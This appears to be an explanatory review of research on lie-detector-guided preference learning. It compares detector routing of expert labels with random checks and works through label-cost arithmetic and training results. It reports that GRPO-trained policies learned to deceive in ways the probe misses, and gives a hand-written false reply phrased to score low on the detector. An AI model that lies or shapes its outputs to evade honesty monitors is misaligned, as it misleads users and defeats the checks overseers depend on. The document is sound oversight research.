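# Choosing which preference labels get expert review: detector-guided allocation compared with random checks

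## Background: expert labels, cheap labels and detectors

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. A labeller, either a person or another AI system, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. That mark is a preference label. Developers collect many thousands of labels and adjust the model to favour the kind of response labellers chose. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in training chatbots.

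A model trained on preference labels can inherit their errors. An expert with time to check the facts will usually pick the truthful response, but expert time is expensive. A hurried or unqualified labeller costs far less but may reward a response that is false and well written. Researchers on this problem call the expert a high-cost labeller and the other a low-cost labeller. Either can be an AI model, with a strong model as the high-cost labeller or a weak one as the low-cost labeller. A developer on a budget has to decide which responses the high-cost labeller will see. The developer could choose them at random or use a detector, which is a classifier that scores how likely a response is to be deceptive. The open question is whether using a detector produces an honest model with fewer expert labels than random selection does.

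Developers have recently come to rely somewhat less on preference learning. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, note that developers now do more of their training with automatically checkable rewards, where a program verifies a mathematical answer or runs code against tests. But many qualities of a good response can't be checked this way, so developers still need preference labels for them.

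### From labels to a trained policy

Most methods rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each response a score R. The probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The chance that a labeller picks a response depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) uses this formula to simulate labellers. Its low-cost labeller scores a lie at 2 and the truth at 1, so it picks the lie 73% of the time. Its high-cost labeller, which represents the expert, scores the lie at −1 and the truth at 1, so it still picks the lie 12% of the time. (The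 paper prints 5%, but the formula gives 12%.)

With real labels the scores are unknown, and developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and response. Training pushes up the quantity

log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)),

which is the Bradley-Terry probability of the observed label, written as a logarithm. Nothing in this procedure refers to the truth. If labellers consistently prefer a certain kind of false answer, the best-fitting reward model gives that kind of answer a high score.

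The next step is to train the policy, which is the model that produces the responses. One common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, eight in Cundy and Gleave's experiments. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes those scoring above the group average more probable and the others less probable. GRPO is an on-policy method because the policy learns from responses it has just generated. During training, the policy can produce responses that no labeller has read and that the reward model overrates.

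A penalty limits how far this search can go. GRPO maximizes

J = R − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy and π₀ a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over responses y that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely have given. Developers add the penalty mainly to keep the text fluent. It has a side effect that matters here: with a large β, a policy that starts out honest has little room to become anything else.

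Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It trains the policy on the stored pairs themselves and raises

log σ( β · [ log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ] )

DPO uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the policy's shift away from the reference model in place of the score. The policy generates no new responses during training, so DPO is off-policy. It is easier to run than GRPO but generally somewhat weaker. It also explores less, which may help when the labels contain errors that a policy could exploit.

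### What a label costs, and what it is worth

Published prices for preference labels are rare. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of one human-annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70, for ten seconds to five minutes of work. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over roughly nine months. Labels from AI judges were often ten to a hundred times cheaper. In the team's budgeting example, $50,000 buys 100,000 human labels at 50 cents each, and the same money would buy a million AI labels at 5 cents each.

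These annotators were not specialists, and the team reports that only people in the relevant field could judge some of the pairs. A doctor's or lawyer's label would presumably cost much more than 70 cents.

Price is also an imperfect guide to reliability. Liu and colleagues measured how often various labelling methods agreed with a set of verified labels that their annotators had made using search engines and AI models. On questions with a fairly objective answer, AI judges alone agreed 75% of the time and people working without AI tools 81%. AI judges with human guidance reached 87%, and 93% when their prompts also included similar examples that people had already labelled. Every method did worse on subjective questions. A "high-cost labeller" may well be a person with good tools, or a combination of people and models, and some of its labels will still be wrong.

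Cundy and Gleave argue for keeping the cheap labels instead of training only on a small expert set, because low-cost labellers remain useful wherever deception isn't the issue. A user can often tell which of two honest replies solved the problem, and users supply these judgements in large numbers.

Evaluators can mistakenly approve a reply that looks right but is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) appears to show this directly. The researchers applied RLHF to two 7-billion-parameter models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs, and paid people to check the output. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per answer, and ten engineering and computing students had ten minutes per program. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed correctness. The share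 of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one question-answering setup, from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. Some wrong answers included invented statistics, and some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

That result is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and easy to game, may account for much of it. When they repaired one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. However, they call their counter-evidence "not comprehensive" in a forum post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*.

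Their main objection, though, is to the training. Wen and colleagues also tested the models before RLHF, when evaluators already accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers, so those figures don't depend on whether RLHF teaches models to mislead. A labeller with that error rate will mark many false answers as better, and the reward model will learn from those labels.

### How a detector works

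The simplest detector is a logistic regression on the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. In a language model each layer reads from and adds to a running vector, the residual stream. The detector takes this vector h at one layer and one token, often the last token of the response, and computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training on responses already marked as truthful or deceptive. Researchers call such a classifier a linear probe. Running it takes almost no extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. The marked examples are expensive because they have to come from a high-cost labeller.

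Definitions of deception vary. Cundy and Gleave call a response deceptive if it contradicts facts given earlier in the conversation. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. An honest mistake is not a lie under the second definition. There is no reason to expect a lie detector to flag such a mistake, so someone would have to catch it another way.

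To turn scores into decisions, a developer sets a threshold, and the detector flags every response that scores above it. Four quantities describe what happens next:

- The lie rate, f, is the share of responses in the data that are deceptive.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of deceptive responses that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truthful responses that it flags by mistake.
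- The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful one. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

AUC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, while TPR and FPR depend on the threshold chosen. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so the detector catches more lies but also wrongly flags more truthful responses. Cundy and Gleave's detector had a near-perfect AUC of 0.993 on an 8-billion-parameter model, but catching more than 99% of lies still meant wrongly flagging over 10% of truthful responses.

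Suppose a developer has 1,000 responses, of which 100 are lies, and a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truthful | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 125 responses, and 64% of them are lies, compared with 10% of all responses. The 64% figure depends heavily on the lie rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 responses were lies, the same detector would flag 8 of them and about 50 truthful responses, so roughly one flag in seven would be correct.

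Detectors do much better on some lies than on others. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (*Caught in the Act*, 2025) tested linear probes on arguments for plausible wrong answers to factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and passed 90% on versions trained to reason. Cundy and Gleave got an AUC of 0.981 from a model with 1 billion parameters, but the lies in their data contradict facts given in the prompt, which probably makes them easier to detect.

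Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared lies that a prompt asked for with lies that came from training. They built 13 models that hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations, and deny it when asked. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the TPR and the share of truthful responses left unflagged. Guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that read activations or output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

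A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on the same kind of hidden-goal denial, with an AUC of up to 0.997. They trained larger probes, which read many layers and tokens at once, on 163,016 varied transcripts. Much of the earlier failure therefore seems to be due to limited training data and simple probes. The preference-learning experiments have mostly used simple probes as detectors.

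### Placing a fixed number of expert labels

A developer has a pool of responses and can afford expert review for only some of them. Cheaper labellers judge the rest. The allocation problem is to find a rule for choosing which responses the experts review.

Under detector routing, flagged responses go to the high-cost labeller and all others to the low-cost labeller. SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), the procedure Cundy and Gleave tested, works this way. The Bradley-Terry formula then combines the judgements of the two responses in a pair into a single preference label. The detector's threshold determines the number of expert reviews, which is 125 in the example above.

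The natural baseline is a random check, in which experts review 125 responses chosen at random instead of the 125 chosen by the detector. On average, the random selection would include 12 or 13 of the 100 lies, while the detector's includes 80. The detector's advantage is large, but this comparison doesn't count the expert labels used to train it.

The two rules also differ in which lies they miss. A random check leaves about 87 lies unreviewed, but they are a fair sample of all the lies, so no style of lying is more likely to escape review than another. Detector routing leaves only 20, but those 20 share whatever kept their scores below the threshold. If a reward model can pick up on that shared feature, a policy can learn to produce it.

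It therefore matters where in the process researchers measure success. The earliest measure is label accuracy, the share of labels that match a verified answer. If low-cost labellers fall for every lie but judge every truthful response correctly, and experts make no mistakes, detector routing gets 98% of the 1,000 judgements right and a random check gets about 91%. Label accuracy does not measure whether the remaining errors form a pattern that training could amplify.

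Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. It is easy to compute, but it is a poor guide to how useful the reward model will be on other tests or in training. Liu and colleagues found that as reward models rose from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench, a widely used test, their scores on other tests did not reliably improve. They also cite several studies in which RewardBench scores had a weak or even inverse relationship with the performance of the models trained on those rewards. For honesty, *Scaling Trends*, by Hollinsworth and colleagues, uses a narrower measure, which is how often the reward model scores an undetected lie above an honest response. If this happens more than 50% of the time, training tends to reward the policy for lying.

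The measure closest to the goal is the honesty of the trained policy. Researchers give the trained model new prompts and count the deceptive responses, usually with another AI model as the judge. Cundy and Gleave's judge, GPT-4o, agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Many of the results are undetected deception rates, meaning the share of all the policy's responses that are deceptive and not flagged by the detector. This rate can be low because the policy tells the truth or because the detector catches its lies, so readers also need the total share of deceptive responses to distinguish the two.

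## Detector routing against random checks: counting the expert labels

Even a detector that flags most lies may not save expert labels, because training it also requires them. Cundy and Gleave count the labels for SOLiD and for random checks in an appendix. Half of all responses in their experiments are lies, and at that rate routing uses more expert labels than random checks would need to make honesty better rewarded than lying. When lies are rarer and a few hundred examples are enough to train the detector, routing can need less than half as many labels as random checks.

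### How SOLiD produces its labels

Cundy and Gleave tested SOLiD on DolusChat, their dataset of 65,000 simulated conversations. Each contains facts given to an AI assistant, a user's question and two replies, one truthful and one deceptive. In one conversation, a designer asks how people will receive her new banner ads. The assistant's instructions mention that a news site will publish criticism the next day calling the company's recent ads cluttered. The truthful reply tells her this, while the deceptive reply predicts that people will like the ads.

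Cundy and Gleave set aside 3,250 of the conversations to train the detector, and used 325 of these to choose its threshold. They then used the detector's flags to route the replies in another 58,500 conversations to the two labellers. They trained policies on the resulting preference labels, some with DPO and others with a reward model and GRPO.

In the experiments, fixed scores stood in for both labellers, so no person or AI judge compared the replies.

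| Response | Who judges it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lie, not flagged | Low-cost labeller | 2 |
| Truth, flagged or not | Either | 1 |
| Lie, flagged | High-cost labeller | −1 |

The 73% and 12% chances given earlier, that a lie beats the truthful reply, come from these scores. Either labeller gives a truthful response a score of 1, so a false alarm wastes an expert label but doesn't lower the response's score.

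The low-cost labeller prefers lies to the truth, rather than being indifferent between them. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about the experiments, Cundy explains that a model willing to lie has fewer constraints. It can claim to have solved a problem it couldn't solve, and a labeller who can't check the claim will prefer it to an admission of failure.

The detector affects the policy only through the preference labels, and the policy never receives a detector score as a reward. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with larger models in 2026, expect this to make the policy less likely to learn to disguise its activations from the probe.

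They also point out two ways in which the set-up is unrealistic. Each response goes to a labeller separately, whereas in practice one labeller would usually compare both responses in a pair. Every pair also contains one truthful response and one lie, which would not be the case in ordinary preference data. This fixes the lie rate at 50%, and the comparison with random checks depends heavily on that rate.

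### The two budgets

Suppose a developer has n_total responses to label, a share f of them are lies, and training the detector takes n_train known lies. Nobody knows yet which responses are lies, so experts read responses at random until they find n_train lies, which takes n_train / f readings on average. If one response in ten is a lie, finding 3,000 lies takes an average of 30,000 readings.

The trained detector then flags a share TPR of the lies and a share FPR of the truthful responses, and experts review everything it flags. The total number of expert labels is

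m = n_train / f + n_total × (TPR × f + FPR × (1 − f))

For a fair comparison, Cundy and Gleave give the random check the same number of labels, m. The random check has no detector to train, so all m labels go to responses drawn at random from the data.

They compare the two methods by the average score that a lie receives. Under routing, a share TPR of lies score −1 and the others score 2:

average score of a lie (routing) = 2 − 3 × TPR

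Under random checks, each lie has a chance of m / n_total of reaching an expert:

average score of a lie (random checks) = 2 − 3 × m / n_total

A truthful response scores 1, so lying is no longer advantageous when the average score of a lie falls below 1. In both formulas, this happens when experts review more than a third of the lies. Under routing, a TPR above one third is enough, whatever the lie rate. Under random checks, experts have to review a third of all responses to catch a third of the lies, because they can't tell in advance which responses are lies. For 120,000 responses, that requires 40,000 expert labels.

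The one-third figure comes from the scores Cundy and Gleave chose. It is the low-cost labeller's bonus for a lie (2 − 1 = 1) divided by the gap between the two labellers' scores for it (2 + 1 = 3). If the low-cost labeller scored a lie at 1.5, experts would need to review only a fifth of the lies.

An average of scores is also a rough guide to training, because the reward model learns from the labels, not the scores. If experts review a random share q of the lies, a lie wins a comparison with probability 0.73 × (1 − q) + 0.12 × q. This falls below one half when q exceeds about 38%, which would raise the requirement from 40,000 labels to about 45,300. The paper doesn't make this adjustment, which matters in one of its examples.

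### Three examples

Cundy and Gleave consider three cases, each with about 120,000 responses and a detector that catches 80% of lies. The first uses the lie rate and detector from their main experiment. The second lowers the lie rate to 10% and keeps the same detector. The third keeps the 10% lie rate but uses a detector trained on 300 lies instead of 3,000, and it wrongly flags 5% of truthful responses instead of 1%.

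| | 50% lies, 3,000 training lies | 10% lies, 3,000 training lies | 10% lies, 300 training lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels to train the detector | 6,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Labels on flagged lies | 48,000 | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Labels on flagged truthful responses | 600 | 1,080 | 5,400 |
| Total expert labels (m) | 54,600 | 40,680 | 18,000 |
| Share of all responses | 45.5% | 33.9% | 15.0% |
| Average score of a lie, routing | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
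| Average score of a lie, random checks | 0.64 | 0.98 | 1.55 |

At a 50% lie rate, both methods lower the score of a lie below 1. Routing lowers it much further, but a developer who only wanted honesty to score better than lying could stop after 40,000 random checks and save 14,600 labels. The detector adds little here because a reviewer choosing responses at random already finds a lie half the time.

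With 10% lies and the same detector, the search for training examples uses almost three quarters of the budget. Spending the same 40,680 labels on random checks exceeds the one-third threshold by only 680 labels. Under the stricter count of labels, random checks fall short, because lies would still win about 52% of comparisons.

The result changes with the detector that needs fewer expert labels. Routing then takes 18,000 labels, which is enough to make honesty score higher than lying. The same number of random checks would leave lies with an average score of 1.55, well above the truth.

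The paper reports scores of −0.29, 0.24 and 1.475 for random checks in these three cases, but its own equation gives the values in the table instead. The error may come from mixing up pairs and responses. Dividing the detector's training labels by 60,000, the number of pairs, gives exactly 1.475 in the last case and 0.23 in the middle one, though it doesn't explain the −0.29. Cundy and Gleave's conclusions still hold after the correction, but random checks at a 10% lie rate pass narrowly rather than comfortably.

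The cheaper detector saves 22,000 expert labels compared with 40,000 random checks, but the value of that saving depends on the price of a label. The saving is about $15,000 at 70 cents a label, the top of the range that Liu and colleagues reported for ordinary annotation. But Cundy estimates that closely checking a single coding-agent transcript for deception could cost thousands of dollars. At $1,000 a transcript, the developer would save $22 million and still pay $18 million.

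### Which lie rates favour routing

The paper covers only these three cases. The figures below apply its formula to other lie rates, assuming 120,000 responses and the same two detectors. Random checks need 40,000 labels in every row.

| Lie rate | Routing, 300 training lies (FPR 5%) | Routing, 3,000 training lies (FPR 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 66,450 | 601,674 |
| 1% | 36,900 | 302,148 |
| 5% | 16,500 | 65,940 |
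| 10% | 18,000 | 40,680 |
| 20% | 25,500 | 35,160 |
| 30% | 34,000 | 39,640 |
| 50% | 51,600 | 54,600 |

The less accurate detector needs fewer than 40,000 expert labels at lie rates from about 0.9% to 37%, with a minimum of about 16,400 near 6%. The more accurate detector needs fewer labels than random checks only at lie rates between about 10% and 31%, and it never saves much more than 5,000.

When lies are rare, finding them takes many expert labels. At a lie rate of 0.5%, experts have to read 60,000 responses to find 300 lies, which is already more than random checks would require. A larger dataset helps because experts do this search only once, while the number of random checks grows with the data. With 1.2 million responses, the detector that needs fewer labels would save labels overall at lie rates down to about 0.09%. With 12,000, it would do so only at rates between about 14% and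 24%.

The upper limit, a 37% lie rate, comes instead from the rule that experts review every response the detector flags. The more lies there are, the more responses the detector correctly flags, and SOLiD sends all of them to experts. At a 50% lie rate, the cheaper detector flags 51,000 responses. Honesty requires experts to see only a third of the lies, but under this rule they see 80%. Reviewing a random 42% of the flagged responses would still cover a third of the lies and would reduce the total to about 21,900 labels, including those for training. Cundy and Gleave suggest relaxing the rule by letting the detector decide the clearest cases. They also tried SOLiD-Defer, which skips expert review of flagged responses altogether.

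The table also shows why a less accurate detector can require fewer expert labels overall. Both detectors catch 80% of lies, so the more accurate one's only advantage is fewer false alarms. At a 10% lie rate, it saves 4,320 expert labels on wrongly flagged responses, but finding the 2,700 extra lies it needs for training takes 27,000. The extra accuracy would reduce the total only in a dataset of more than 750,000 responses. With 120,000, the less accurate detector needs fewer labels at every lie rate.

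This result depends on the two detectors having the same TPR. A small training set that also lowered the TPR would let more lies through to the low-cost labeller. This damage would not appear in the label count, which would fall because the detector would flag fewer responses.

### Finding lies to train on

A few hundred examples may well be enough to train a detector, at least for the kinds of lie in its training data. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained language models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. Fine-tuning is a heavier method than a linear probe, yet most of the improvement came from the first 400 or so examples. On types of lie in the training data, AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95.

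The detector reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types of lie, and adding more varied training data didn't help. A developer's 300 lies would therefore have to include the main kinds of lie in the dataset. Random reading makes this hard if some kinds are much rarer than others. If a kind makes up 1% of lies, a random sample of 300 lies will contain about three.

Hopkins and colleagues also found that the labels were unreliable. They first labeled responses as lies using simple signals, such as a model contradicting an answer it had given earlier. A stronger AI judge with access to the correct answers then changed about a quarter of these labels. The label-count formula assumes that one expert reading settles whether a response is a lie. If each response needed two readings, the search would require twice as many labels. With 10% lies and 300 training examples, this would add only 3,000 labels,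 but at a 1% lie rate it would add 30,000 and eliminate the reduction in expert labels.

Developers can avoid the search by asking a model to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues added instructions such as "Please be deceptive in your response" to the prompt, and got verified pairs of truthful and deceptive replies for about 90% of prompts. Their detectors separated these instructed lies from the truthful replies almost perfectly. But when the models deceived without instruction, the detectors flagged only 9% of the lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter one.

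Those rates are far below the one-third threshold. In Cundy and Gleave's formula, they give a lie an average score of 1.73 or 1.94, so lying would be rewarded much more than telling the truth. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. Many worked by omission or euphemism, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply did. An expert might not have marked all of them down either. Still, a developer who trained the detector on instructed lies and measured its TPR on more instructed lies would have no warning of the problem.

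Another shortcut is to reuse a detector trained on someone else's data. This avoids the search but tends to raise the number of false alarms. With 120,000 responses, a 10% lie rate and a detector set to catch 90% of lies, experts would review 10,800 flagged lies. Routing would then need fewer expert labels than 40,000 random checks only if the detector wrongly flagged less than about 27% of truthful responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested such borrowed detectors, also set to catch 90% of lies, on two families of open models. For Llama models, the detectors wrongly flagged between 3.7% and 14% of truthful responses, which would preserve a good part of the reduction in labels. For Qwen models, they wrongly flagged between 43% and 67%, so random checks would have needed fewer labels.

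Cundy and Gleave propose, but did not test, a more gradual approach in which the developer retrains the detector as expert labels come in and uses it to choose what the experts read next. At a 10% lie rate, 64% of the responses that the cheaper detector flags are lies, so experts could find a new lie in every one or two readings instead of every ten. They would be reading those responses anyway under SOLiD, so the new training data would require no extra reading. However, every lie found this way would be one the detector had already caught. To learn about the lies it misses, experts would also have to read some unflagged responses, which means running random checks as well.

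### Lies that the detector misses

All these comparisons assume that the policy doesn't adapt to the detector. The average score of −0.4 under routing holds for a policy whose lies resemble those in the data, 80% of which the detector flags. But a lie that stays below the threshold scores 2, the highest score available and twice the score for the truth. A policy that told only such lies would score 2 every time, even if the detector caught 99% of the lies in the original data.

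Lies that the detector scores low are not hard to write. Cundy and Gleave took a question asking whether a company's environmental claims had been independently verified. The claims were made up, and the dataset's deceptive reply, a plain yes, got a detector score above 0.9999. They then wrote another false reply by hand, using words such as "unfortunately" that often appear in the truthful responses, and it scored 0.07.

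Random checks don't have this weakness because they miss every style of lie equally often. A developer who pays for 40,000 random checks instead of 18,000 routed labels gets some protection for the extra money, but the label count doesn't reflect that protection.

Whether a policy learns to lie in ways the detector misses depends on how it is trained and on how many successful lies the labels contain. In the main experiment, a detector that catches 80% of lies misses about 12,000, and each of these has a 73% chance of being preferred to the truthful reply it is paired with. When Cundy and Gleave trained policies on labels like these, some learned to evade the detector and others became mostly honest.

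## Training on detector-routed labels: when policies became honest

In the 2025 experiments, detector routing produced mostly honest policies when the detector caught at least about 90% of lies. When it caught fewer than about 70%, policies trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their responses, and the detector missed most of those lies. The training algorithm and the size of the KL penalty also mattered a great deal. Cundy and Gleave did not train any policies on randomly checked labels, so any comparison with random checks rests partly on inference.

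### The conversations, the models and the judge

Cundy and Gleave had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash write the DolusChat conversations from outlines. Each outline gave a setting, the user's role, a reason for the AI assistant to lie and a type of lie (omission, fabrication, exaggeration or minimization). The outlines also varied in how hard the lie would be to get away with. For example, a lie to a senior executive about facts due to come out the next day is riskier than a lie to a junior employee about facts that will stay secret.

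In one conversation, the assistant is an app that recommends entertainment. Its instructions include a log entry about a filtering fault on September 1st that caused the app to recommend age-inappropriate content to children. The chief financial officer has heard rumours and asks whether anything unusual happened recently. The truthful reply describes the incident. The deceptive reply denies it and adds, correctly, that app use has grown by 12% this month.

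Cundy and Gleave tested the finished policies on 5% of the conversations, which they had not used for the detector or for preference learning. Most of their runs used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 1-billion and 3-billion versions for comparison. Meta had already trained these models to be honest, but the 8-billion model still lied in 22% of its responses to DolusChat prompts before any further training. Cundy and Gleave checked these lies by hand and found that many came from conversations in which outsiders had compromised the assistant and were forcing it to lie, and that others were harmless.

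Each policy was trained in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the replies that the simulated labellers had chosen, which produced the reference model for the KL penalty. The second was either DPO or GRPO, and both started from the same reference model and labels.

GPT-4o then read the policies' responses to the test prompts and marked each one truthful or deceptive. Cundy and Gleave labelled 100 responses themselves, and GPT-4o agreed with 91% of their labels. When they rechecked the nine disagreements, they found that their own labels were wrong in three.

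Even so, the judge was probably too lenient. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared its instructions with stricter ones that also counted omissions and misleading framing as deception. They applied both to 200 responses from an 8-billion-parameter policy they had trained with a detector that caught 70% of lies. The deception rate was 57.5% under the original instructions and 74% under the stricter ones. A person who could see neither verdict reviewed the 33 disagreements and agreed with the stricter instructions in 28. For the model before training, the two rates were much closer, at 23.5% and 30%. The 2025 figures therefore probably understate how often the policies lied, especially policies whose training had favoured subtle lies.

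### How many lies the detector has to catch

Cundy and Gleave varied the threshold of a single detector, which changed its TPR, and trained a policy on the labels each threshold produced. The table shows three policies they examined closely, using 100 prompts for each. The two middle columns follow from the labellers' scores.

| Algorithm | TPR | Average score of a lie (truth = 1) | Comparisons a lie wins | Policy's responses that were lies |
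|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |

The first row matters most for allocating expert labels. At a TPR of 57%, lies scored well below the truth on average and lost most of their comparisons. Based on the label count alone, any TPR above one third should have made honesty the better choice. But the policy lied almost every time, because it had moved towards the minority of lies that the detector missed, which still scored 2.

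The change from deceptive to honest policies was abrupt, but the TPR at which it happened is uncertain. In the main text, Cundy and Gleave put the rise to over 85% deception at a TPR of about 75% in one passage and 70% in another, while in an appendix they put the change nearer 60%. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from their research organization, FAR.AI, reports deception rates above 85% at TPRs of 60–70% and below 25% at TPRs above 80%. The team ran as few as two random seeds per setting, so some of this variation may be noise. Policies trained at TPRs above 90% were mostly honest at all three model sizes. At intermediate TPRs, the results varied too much to show whether larger models did better.

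Training at a high TPR made the model more honest, lowering its rate of lying from 22% to 8%. A policy that lies 25% of the time is about as honest as the original model, despite learning from labellers who prefer undetected lies.

The deceptive policies had largely learned to pass the detector. When Cundy and Gleave measured detection with the same threshold they had used in labelling, the detector flagged hardly any of these policies' lies. A developer in this position has a dishonest model and a detector that flags few problems, which Cundy describes as being worse off than at the start. Many of the unflagged lies still scored well above typical truthful responses, so a lower threshold would have caught some of them but also produced more false alarms.

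### DPO lied less than GRPO

Policies trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of their responses at the TPRs that Cundy and Gleave consider realistic. Their deception rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, the rate never exceeded 65%, and on average the DPO policies lied half as often as the GRPO ones.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO gets a score for every response it samples, so it can learn which kinds of lie the reward model rates highly. DPO has only one fixed pair of replies per prompt. It can learn that labellers often prefer lies, but it gets little information about which lies succeed.

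If DPO learned only how often labellers prefer lies, its policies would lie at about the rate at which lies win comparisons. At a TPR of 82%, that rate would be 23%, but the measured rate of lying was 15%. For the GRPO policy at a TPR of 57%, the same calculation gives 38%, far below the measured 93%. Cundy and Gleave found that the DPO results followed this kind of trend much more closely than the GRPO results did.

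DPO's policies may have stayed honest because DPO learned less from the labels, so this result doesn't make it the better algorithm overall. In that case it would also learn less about what makes a response useful, and DolusChat has no measure of usefulness that would show this. Cundy and Gleave note that the gap between DPO and on-policy methods isn't usually this large. A complete DPO experiment took about 6 hours on two H100 graphics processors, compared with 16 hours for GRPO.

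### The KL penalty

Cundy and Gleave also varied β, the weight of the KL penalty, in their GRPO runs. With a TPR of about 68%, the deception rate fell from a peak of 95% to as little as 25% as β rose from 0 to 0.5. With β below 0.05, around 90% of responses were lies that the detector missed. The text also deteriorated, becoming repetitive and formulaic at the lowest settings. With a TPR of about 91%, changing β had much less effect. DPO policies trained at a similar TPR lied in under 10% of responses whatever the value of β.

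The GRPO objective helps to explain why β matters so much. The policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

where π₀(y) is its probability under the reference model and R(y) its score from the reward model. If a kind of lie scores 1 point more than the truth, training multiplies the odds of that lie by exp(1/β). This factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, the default in these experiments, and about 7 at β = 0.5.

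Suppose the reference model tells such lies 5% of the time and the truth otherwise. The best policy under this objective then lies more than 99% of the time at β = 0.1 and 28% of the time at β = 0.5. Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, and the 5% is only an assumption, but these rates are close to the 95% and 25% that Cundy and Gleave measured.

The same formula may explain why β mattered less at a TPR of 91%. If the reward model can't separate the lies that the detector missed from the ones it caught, it gives all lies a similar, low score. Lying then lowers the reward, so a weaker penalty should not make the policy lie more. Cundy and Gleave similarly think that policies were honest at the higher TPR because the reward model had not learned from the few undetected lies, while at the lower TPR much of the honesty came from the penalty.

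The penalty protects honesty only if the reference model is honest. Cundy and Gleave found that supervised fine-tuning had not taught their reference models to lie at a substantial rate. But in the run that Hollinsworth and colleagues re-judged, the reference model's deception rate under the lenient instructions was 39%, compared with 23.5% for the original model. Imitating the chosen replies had made the model less honest before GRPO-style training began.

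### Why a high TPR works

The proposed explanation is that a high TPR leaves the reward model too few undetected lies to learn from. The preference-learning data contain 58,500 lies. At a TPR of 60%, about 23,400 go undetected, which gives the reward model plenty of examples to learn what they have in common. At 95%, only about 2,900 go undetected. The reward model is then also more likely to treat a lie it is unsure about as detected, because nearly all the lies it has seen were.

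To test this, Cundy and Gleave trained a second type of reward model to learn the labellers' scores directly, rather than only which reply won. The scores give much better information about which lies the detector missed. If undetected lies are the problem, this reward model should make policies more deceptive, and it did. Policies trained with it became honest only above a TPR of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the standard reward model in the same appendix.

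They also measured what share of undetected lies this reward model classified as lies. The share was close to zero when the detector caught almost every lie and about 70% when the TPR was 60%. The reward model classified truthful responses almost perfectly at every TPR.

Cundy and Gleave nevertheless doubt that this explains the whole effect. When the TPR dropped from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognized rose from about 35% to about 55%, while the policy's rate of lying rose from about 25% to about 90%. They think such a modest improvement in the reward model is unlikely, on its own, to make lying almost four times as common.

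The KL formula offers a possible answer to that doubt. It divides the score difference by β before exponentiating, so small differences have large effects. At β = 0.1, moving a lie from 0.3 points below the truth to 0.3 points above it multiplies the odds of lying by about 400. A gradual improvement in the reward model could therefore change the policy suddenly once some kind of lie began to outscore the truth. This would be consistent with the abrupt change that Cundy and Gleave saw, but nobody has tested whether it explains the size of the jump.

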